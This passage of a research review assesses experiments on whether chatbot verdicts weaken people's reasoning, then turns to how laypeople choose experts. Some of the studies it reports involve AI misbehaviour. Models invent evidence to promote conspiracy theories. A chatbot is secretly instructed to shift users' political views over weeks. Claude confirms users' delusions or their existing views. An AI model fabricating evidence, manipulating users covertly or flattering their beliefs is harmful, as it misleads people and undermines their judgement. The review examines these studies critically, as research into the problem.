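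The experiment with identical information is the most useful one here because it suggests that people get less out of the same facts when those facts have already been combined for them. That is close to what happens when someone reads a chatbot's conclusion on a phone ban instead of the studies. But the topics, planting vegetables and living healthily, are not very contested, and participants didn't have to reconcile conflicting sources to write their advice. They also rated the depth of their own learning, which they may judge badly. Hedrih adds that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so people who needed the answer might have read the summaries more carefully.

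### Knowing more about politics

A person who writes a thin answer after using a chatbot may still have learned the main facts. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested this with political questions. They first surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their vote. But when asked where they had got political information, only 9% of people named chatbots, while 54% named television, so the true share is uncertain. Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 87% thought the answers were accurate.

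The researchers then ran a trial in which 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants researched two of the topics using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, average agreement was 0.67 higher for true statements than for false ones. Researching a topic widened this gap by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of search changed the gap by only 0.02, and chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

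A second trial, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to persuade users or to support their existing beliefs. The instructions made no clear difference to what people learned. This trial had no search group, so the comparison with search uses only the 1,147 people in the first trial, not all 2,858.

The first trial was also less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The 95% interval for the difference between chatbots and search runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Since the benefit of researching a topic was 0.26, the chatbots' benefit could have been about a third smaller than that, or 50% larger. Luettgau and colleagues write that this interval encloses the range of effects they had decided in advance to treat as negligible, but to show practical equivalence, the interval must fall inside that range. The trial gives no sign that chatbots were worse than search,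 but it can't rule out a modest difference.

*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body where most of the researchers worked, says that chatbots "left people better informed, not worse". That fairly describes these results, but people can become better informed without getting better at reasoning.

Suppose Maya and Tom are both unsure whether a claim about immigration figures is true, and rate their agreement at 4 out of 7. Maya asks a chatbot, reads that the claim is true, and moves to 6. Tom finds two reports that seem to conflict, notices that only one of them counts students, and also moves to 6. On this measure, they have gained the same amount of knowledge. If they come across a claim about asylum figures next week and can't look it up, Tom has had practice that might help him and Maya hasn't. The trial could not detect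 this difference, because it tested people straight after their research and on the topics they had looked up. Tom might also have had good practice but reached the wrong conclusion, and he would then have scored worse than Maya.

The part of the trial closest to contested questions measured how far people agreed with progressive and conservative opinions on the four topics. Researching a topic moved people slightly towards the progressive views, about as much with chatbots as with search. There is no agreed way to mark these opinions right or wrong, so the shift could reflect good reasoning, one-sided sources or both.

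*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) suggests one reason two people might learn different amounts from the same chatbot. The researchers analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people discussed political issues such as crime and unemployment in the US and India. The chatbot had instructions to guide people through news articles without giving them the final answers. When the chatbot spent more of the conversation explaining, people became more confident that they understood the issue, only partly because they reflected more. But more explanation was linked to greater knowledge only through the mental effort people showed in their messages.

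The researchers measured that effort crudely, by counting words associated with reasoning and uncertainty, and they had no comparison group without AI. People who were going to learn more anyway may have written more thoughtful messages. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a good explanation can make people feel they understand an issue without teaching them much about it.

### Telling real news from false

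The first large experiment on AI fact-checks found that they can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. One group saw only the headlines, another also saw fact-checks written by humans, a third saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, and a fourth could choose whether to see the ChatGPT fact-checks. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

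Among those asked about belief, human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 0.9, so ChatGPT's fact-checks may have had no effect.

ChatGPT 3.5 correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines. But it labelled only 3 of the 20 true ones as true, called 4 false, and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13. The human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, the ones ChatGPT 3.5 judged least accurately. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points.

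This result has dated quickly, because newer chatbots can search for recent news. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o with Google search. This setup classified 49 of 55 news items correctly before the study began. The researchers removed the six it got wrong, so their experiment shows what happens when the AI is nearly always right. It did not test whether Grok is that accurate on real posts.

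The study followed 67 people through sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, they first judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated. They then discussed the same items with the chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

Participants' accuracy on the items they discussed with the AI rose by an average of 21 percentage points. When they started out wrong, they changed their answer in 81% of conversations. But when they judged new items alone at the end of the session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the drop came from failing to spot fakes. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI systems like this one "undermine long-term independent judgment".

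The data do not fully support that conclusion. The judgements at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting effects, because in weeks 2 and 4 people made them two weeks after last using the chatbot. Accuracy on these judgements fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so this could be a real loss of skill or no change.

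The drop at the end of the sessions was 8.5 points larger, but it isn't clear that the two drops really differ. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to 20.5 points. We therefore can't tell from these data whether people did worse right after using the chatbot than at other times.

The most serious problem is that everyone used the chatbot, so there was no control group. People who judged the same items without it might also have got worse, perhaps because they got bored or because the fakes in week 4 happened to be harder. Each person judged only two new fakes at the end of a session, so a single mistake halved their score on fakes. The 67 participants made at most 134 of these judgements per week, on items from a pool of 49, so a few unusually convincing images could have had a large effect.

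Fatigue may also have contributed, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. The last four items came at the end of a 40-minute session, and by the third session people may have lost patience sooner. If people were equally tired at the end of every session, that would lower all three scores but would not explain a fall from week to week.

The researchers recruited 105 people, of whom 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The analysis follows the remaining 67 throughout, so changes in who was in the sample can't have caused the decline. But dropout limits whom the results apply to, since people who stay in a study for a month may be more patient, or more interested in AI, than those who leave.

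The paper's title claims that the conversations built no lasting skill, which is better supported than the claim that they undermined existing skill. The judgements at the start of the sessions make a large improvement unlikely, unless the later items were much harder. But over the month, 18 of the 67 participants went from doubting the chatbot to saying it had taught them how to spot false news.

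The researchers sorted participants into five types based on their comments, and those 18 made up one type. The types deserve little weight, because the paper uses one person's remark about having been "fairly passive" to illustrate both growing scepticism about AI and growing dependence on it.

Rani and colleagues also tested whether any of 21 features of the conversations correlated with unaided judgement. People did better on new fakes if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29, *p* = 0.047) and worse if it had asked how confident they were (−0.42, *p* = 0.003). With 21 tests, we would expect about one to reach *p* < 0.05 by chance, so the result for guiding questions is tentative and needs testing in a later experiment.

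Even a better version of this study would apply mostly to disputed facts. Each item was either real or fake, and people could sometimes tell which by looking for odd shadows in a picture. That skill is little help in deciding whether the benefits of a phone ban outweigh its harms.

### What each study measured

None of these studies tested how well people argue about a new dispute after losing access to AI, which would be the most direct test of whether AI verdicts erode reasoning. Liu and colleagues removed the AI and used conflicting texts in their reading experiment, but their questions had right answers.

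| Study | What it measured | Result | Did it test people alone on new questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues | Argument quality, and recall of sources | Starting with AI went with better essays in 10 minutes, and with worse essays and recall in 30 | No |
| Stadler and colleagues | Argument quality | Weaker justifications with ChatGPT 3.5 than with Google | No |
| Melumad and Yun | Self-rated learning, and the length and originality of advice | Less of each after AI summaries than after web search | No |
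| Luettgau and colleagues | Knowledge, as agreement with true and false statements | Similar gains with chatbots and search | No |
| Furniturewala and colleagues | Knowledge and confidence | Explanations went with more knowledge only through people's own effort | No |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Beliefs and willingness to share, with fact-checks in view | No clear change in discernment with ChatGPT 3.5, and a gain with human fact-checks | No |
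| Rani and colleagues | Beliefs with AI, and unaided discernment | Higher accuracy with AI, and a fall in unaided accuracy of uncertain cause | Yes, but without a control group |

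## Whether people adopt AI verdicts unchecked, and how far their beliefs move

Rani and colleagues' chatbot usually changed people's minds when they had misjudged a news item. But it gave them a verdict and reasons together, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two convinced them.

Suppose Maya and Tom each ask a chatbot whether school phone bans raise marks, and both end up believing that they do. Maya defers to the chatbot on the conclusion, believing it because the chatbot told her so. Tom instead bases his belief on a study the chatbot described, in which marks rose at schools with a ban and stayed level at similar schools without one.

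To separate these routes, researchers can withhold the reasons and see whether people still change their minds, which would be deference. They can also keep the reasons but attribute them to someone else. If people's beliefs move just as far, the AI's standing did not convince them. The routes overlap, though. Tom hasn't read the study, and if the chatbot made it up, he has deferred on the evidence instead of the conclusion.

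### Planting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people defer to a chatbot by making it give wrong answers. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

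In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale. People with access opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

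The third experiment, with 450 people, added a group who earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had got it right. Everyone in this experiment had the chatbot for all but one question, and the "no AI" figure comes from that question.

| Group | Correct with no AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
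| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns include questions on which people had the chatbot but didn't open it.

The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many of those people would probably have given the tempting answer anyway. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points in the first experiment. If they affected only the 53% of questions on which people opened the chat, accuracy on those questions fell by 14.3 / 0.53 = 27 points. So of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer, the chatbot led about 27 away from a right one.

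The chatbot also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, a rise of about 12 points. Accuracy rose by only about 5 points, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident than others.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who had opened the chat at least twice got 71% right when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. People in a hurry therefore have more to gain from an accurate chatbot, but they may not have time to notice its mistakes.

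When people consulted the chatbot, they rejected its wrong answers 42% of the time if they received bonuses and feedback, compared with 20% if they didn't. Shaw and Nave count this as a reduction in surrender. But the bonuses and feedback improved scores even more among people who had no AI, so people with a wrong chatbot scored about 19 points lower than those without AI, up from 12 points without the bonuses and feedback. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

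### Surrender or sensible trust

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that takes place in an AI. In their theory, a person who offloads a task onto System 3 uses the AI's output while still thinking through the problem, whereas a person who surrenders takes the output as their own answer with little or no scrutiny.

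Shaw and Nave's experiments show that people often follow a chatbot's answers, but they don't test whether the chatbot is a third system of thought. People might have copied answers from a classmate or a textbook just as readily. The experiments would have needed a comparison group that got the same answers from a person or a book to show that AI has a distinct effect.

They also couldn't observe whether people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. They classed a wrong answer as surrender if the person had followed the chatbot, and by that measure people surrendered in 73% of such cases across the experiments. Someone who read the rationale, thought about it and found it convincing counts the same as someone who pasted in the answer.

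Following the chatbot may also have been reasonable. Nobody warned participants that it would be wrong half the time, and ChatGPT's usual record on such puzzles would have led many to expect better. Someone who gets 46% of these questions right alone and expects the chatbot to get 95% right should usually follow it, and philosophers who favour deferring to reliable sources would agree. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), which reports on their work, adds that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people.

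People did no worse on average with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than they did alone. Its wrong answers lowered their accuracy, but its right answers made up for the loss. In the third experiment, participants without bonuses or feedback got 50% right with the chatbot and 42% without it. Participants given bonuses and feedback got 63% right with it and 64% without it.

After finding out that the chatbot made mistakes, people became twice as likely to reject its wrong answers and slightly more likely to accept its right ones. Their trust seems to have responded to the chatbot's record, which would not have happened if they had simply stopped thinking. But they did not check much, since anyone could have found the mistake in the ball's price by adding two numbers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence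 test were less likely to.

Errors are harder to catch when a person asks Grok about political violence than in these experiments, because the person gets no feedback after the answer and can't check it with simple arithmetic. But people also have long-held convictions about politics, so they may reject a verdict that they would have accepted on a puzzle.

### Whether visible reasoning increases deference

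Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning steps, or a summary of them, along with their answers. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this display can encourage people to defer to the chatbot. The steps shown may not be how the chatbot reached its answer, but they resemble a person thinking aloud. A reader who sees "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering the evidence" may conclude that the chatbot has understood the problem and weighed the evidence.

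Lack and colleagues argue that visible reasoning makes a chatbot seem like the sort of thing that could judge a question, and that people defer to it if they also believe it judges better than they do. They don't claim that visible reasoning always makes people defer, since people regard plenty of other humans as thinking beings without asking them to interpret a contract. They published the argument in November 2026 and ran no experiment to test it.

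They also recommend that people never ask models for reasons. That seems too strong to me for contested questions, because readers can check a reason even if it played no part in producing the verdict. Landes and colleagues' experiment on everyday dilemmas also counts against the idea that reasons make people defer more, since sensible reasons moved people no further than the recommendation alone. However, the experiment didn't test the effect of showing people step-by-step thinking.

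### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI can change minds with facts comes from people who believe conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered the particular evidence each person found convincing. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought that facts would do little to shift such beliefs because they met deep psychological needs. The researchers suspected instead that the facts had not been specific enough.

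This result alone doesn't rule out that participants deferred to a source they thought clever. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the conversation. The AI still reduced belief when it stated that its goal was to change people's minds, when it was brief, and when it gave information without trying to persuade. It had no detectable effect when it tried to persuade people without counter-evidence. With only about 160 people per version, the study could have missed a small effect, but most of the AI's effect clearly came from the evidence.

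*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports another experiment, with 955 people, that varied who seemed to be giving the evidence. Talking to the model reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on special respect for AI.

These results seem to conflict with the bat-and-ball experiments, in which people readily accepted answers with only a short rationale. The difference may be how much people cared about their starting view. Someone who has long believed the moon landing was faked needs a reason to stop, while someone new to a puzzle may welcome any answer. If so, people will defer to AI verdicts most on disputed questions they haven't thought about before. Nobody has tested this directly by varying both the strength of people's convictions and whether the AI gives reasons.

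### Talking people into them

A chatbot's factual claims help people only if they are true, and people can rarely tell during the conversation whether they are. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue either for or against it.

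One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supported the claim with invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Most people's confidence changed much less, but on average it also rose after the first conversation and fell after the second.

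| Chatbot | Change in belief after it argued against the theory | Change after it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

People rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. With the first two chatbots, the difference in size between the rise and the fall could easily be due to chance. People also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, an AI fact-checker rated 23% of the claims supporting conspiracy theories as false, compared with 5% of the claims against them.

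Tom's position now looks less secure. He asked for evidence and weighed it, as a good reasoner would, but he relied on the chatbot for the facts. His method works as long as the chatbot tells the truth. People who said they trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, in both directions, which suggests that trust in a source affects how much weight people give its evidence.

The results favoured the truth in some ways. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Corrections given straight afterwards left people less inclined to believe the theory than they had been at the start. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate removed most of its ability to mislead, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory. It could still mislead people a little by choosing true facts and leaving out their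 context.

The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points when they were told to promote it and allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2, given the same instructions, mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. Users who don't know a chatbot's instructions can't tell which of these conversations they are having.

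About nine in ten of the theories that participants chose were false, so researchers could score people's beliefs as better or worse. The findings apply to disputed facts. On a policy question, a chatbot could lead people to either side using only facts, and without an agreed answer, researchers could not show that it had misled them.

### A comparison with citizens' deliberation

When a question has no agreed answer, researchers can judge a change of opinion by comparing it with the change that follows a good discussion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives its views on some proposals, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and then gives its views again.

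Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, for about ten minutes. Three quarters discussed proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The 65 proposals, such as giving every adult $1,000 a month, came from four earlier deliberative polls. The chatbots were not instructed to persuade anyone. Afterwards, 44% of those who had discussed the proposals said their views had changed.

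Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. The pattern was statistically significant both for the proposals on national politics (*p* = 0.02) and for those on how chatbots should behave, which made up about half the total (*p* = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six chatbots changed people's views in much the same way.

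This is reassuring about the direction in which chatbots move people, but it doesn't show how they do it. A chatbot that gave only bare verdicts, and whose users all accepted them, would score well as long as those verdicts matched the polls' outcomes. Hewitt and colleagues similarly point out that people may reach the same opinions through very different mental processes. They also accept that a chatbot could sometimes do better than a deliberative poll, for example by mentioning a fact the organisers left out.

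The deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chatbots left the gap unchanged. People's views also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this. The deliberative polls may also have narrowed the gap because people had to listen to someone who disagreed with them, as Mill wanted.

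### Open arguments and hidden ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, arguments packed with facts and evidence persuaded people most, and the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. Both findings fit the conspiracy experiments, in which apparent evidence changed people's beliefs whether or not it was true.

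In experiments like these, people agree to discuss a political issue with a chatbot designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbot to spend the next eight weeks arguing against that person's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of those then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

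| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

A main reason for the gap is that the chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations. Four in ten people never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage one.

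That explains only part of the gap. Giving people the modified chatbot raised the share who met at least one of its arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, which is still only a fifth of 0.36. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it spent a median of 54 words per conversation on it, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets gives a person much less to think about than a sustained argument.

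The timing of the measurements also favoured the open conversation. Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards, but by then some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the shift was 0.101. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.22, still more than six times the effect of the hidden arguments.

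This is good news for anyone worried that a company could quietly change its users' politics by altering a chatbot's instructions. Even these restrained hints made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it. But people who ask for an AI verdict, such as which side is more violent, have already raised the subject. Grok can address it directly, so the exchange is more like the open conversation. The two still differ, because Grok's reply may be only one paragraph and the user may already suspect Grok of bias.

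About 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

Two experiments in 2026 followed people's moral views for two weeks after they had talked to a chatbot. In the smaller one, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In other scenarios, a second chatbot talked about something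 unrelated to morality.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people had ratings low enough to be included. Ratings hardly changed after the unrelated conversations.

These shifts are hard to interpret because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody argues with them. The comparison scenarios started at an average of about 5.5, where movements up and down would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses excluded this explanation, but randomly choosing which way the chatbot argued in each scenario would have been a better safeguard.

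Among the 47 people who returned, the shift had not clearly faded over the two weeks. Their ratings moved slightly further, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant, so the data don't clearly support the researchers' claim that the effect grew stronger.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used a stronger design. They randomly assigned 124 people to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One based its arguments on moral rules that people should never break, and the other argued for whichever action would do the most good overall. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with their chatbot and gave a judgement on each. The researchers used the pattern of answers to give each person separate scores for how strongly they favoured rules and outcomes.

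The two groups had similar scores a week before the conversations. Immediately after the conversations, people who had talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on favouring outcomes than the other group, and two weeks later they still scored 0.73 higher. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 higher on favouring rules at first and 0.53 higher two weeks later. Since both groups answered the same dilemmas, a general drift towards the middle can't explain the differences.

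These are large effects on questions that divide philosophers. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the answers they gave after talking to the chatbot. Both chatbots also argued for their conclusions, so a person who now favours outcomes might have understood a good argument for doing so or just got used to the chatbot's way of talking. Asking participants to explain their judgements and answer an objection, as Hills's account of understanding would suggest, would help distinguish the two.

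### What people ask of Claude

In these experiments, researchers chose the topic and usually told the chatbot what to argue. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 checked each conversation for three ways it could undermine the person's own judgement, and rated each one absent, mild, moderate or severe.

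| What the AI model looked for | A severe case | Share rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | A user hands over moral judgement and says they trust only Claude's guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | A user leaves many personal decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

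The rates come from Anthropic's research summary, which also puts the rate of mild cases at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe cases were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and occurred in less than 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 severe cases of the first type.

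A conversation with the potential to distort someone's beliefs may not actually distort them. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative, gets a firm yes, and leaves him. The conversation has that potential because Claude heard only her side. But he may really be manipulative, and she may have made up her mind before she asked. The transcript doesn't show what he is like, what she values, or how she feels about the breakup a month later.

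Sharma and colleagues therefore looked separately for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600, but none of distorted value judgements. They regard these figures as a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. Some apparent cases could also be mistakes, since nobody interviewed the users.

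Severe cases of distorted belief were so rare that the AI model rating the conversations could have produced about two thirds of them by wrongly rating just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

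The study also doesn't count how often people defer, and Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deferring is not in itself a harm. If a user asks Claude whether a claim is true, gets an accurate answer and believes it without a second thought, that would normally not count as a problem. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by endorsing a view the user already held, rather than by giving a verdict that the user deferred to.

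Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had higher approval than average. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or value judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values. It stayed high when they appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, perhaps because they still didn't know it was false.

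## Whether depending on AI differs in kind from depending on experts

Someone who adopts Grok's verdict on political violence is relying on an outside source, as people have long relied on doctors, newspapers and well-read friends. If relying on AI differs from this only in degree, people can keep choosing their sources as they always have, perhaps with more care. But if it differs in kind, some of their usual methods of choosing sources won't work, however carefully they use them.

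A feature of AI is a difference in degree if human advisers have it to a lesser extent, so that people can deal with it in familiar ways. It is a difference in kind if no human adviser has anything like it, or if it stops a test that works on people from working on AI.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Hardwig had described trust in experts as blind. Goldman replied that someone who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that they are better than a rival's. He listed five kinds of evidence:

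- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree
- credentials, and ratings by people qualified to judge
- interests and biases
- track records

Suppose two economists debate a rent cap in front of a tenant who knows no economics. She can't tell whether their figures are right, but she may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because people can be coached to give them.

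Polish is even weaker evidence that an answer is right when the answer comes from a chatbot. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that people may believe an article on physics partly because the author writes like a physicist. Few people can write that way without having studied physics. A chatbot can sound like an expert in any field, even when its answer is wrong. The tenant also learns less from seeing a chatbot answer every objection, since it can nearly always produce an answer.

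Credentials are also less useful for judging chatbots than for judging human experts. Goldman treats a medical degree as a form of agreement among experts, since examiners who know medicine have decided that the doctor does too. A chatbot's closest equivalent is its scores on standard tests. Magnus objects that one chatbot's score can't be used to judge another, and that companies keep adjusting their chatbots, so last month's score may be for a system that no longer exists. A doctor's competence also changes, but rarely that quickly.

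A layperson can check whether an expert has a conflict of interest without knowing the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Laypeople can check AI in the same way, because anyone can find out who owns a chatbot and what the owner has said about politics.

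Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of who is an expert. A layperson doesn't know the right answers in advance, but some become easy to check later. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows the subject.

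In one respect this test works better on AI, because researchers can put the same questions to many systems, and can ask more of them than any human expert would agree to answer. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* explains that the models had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had given each claim, which is harder than saying "true" or "false". DeVerna and colleagues concluded that models need carefully selected evidence to be reliable on politics, even when they can reason at length and search the web.

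How accurate chatbots are also depends on the questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), an audit by a company that rates news sources, found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January, when tested on ten false claims then spreading online. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published in August, reported that chatbots did well when researchers asked them 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The models may have improved by then, or the questions may have been easier. Someone asking about a local council can't use either result to estimate the chance of a right answer.

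Goldman's tests may be too demanding even for judging human experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that people would need expertise to use the tests properly. The tenant might not know, for example, that the unanswered objections were silly. If that is right, people's trust in human experts has a weaker basis than Goldman hoped, and trust in AI looks less unusual.

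### Five friends and one chatbot

AI causes the most trouble when people rely on agreement among advisers. Goldman warns against simply counting how many advisers agree. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence for his opinion. The same is true of a follower who agrees only some of the time, if he is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

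Suppose Maya asks five friends whether a claim about immigration figures is true. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she goes with the majority, the chance that at least three of them are right is:

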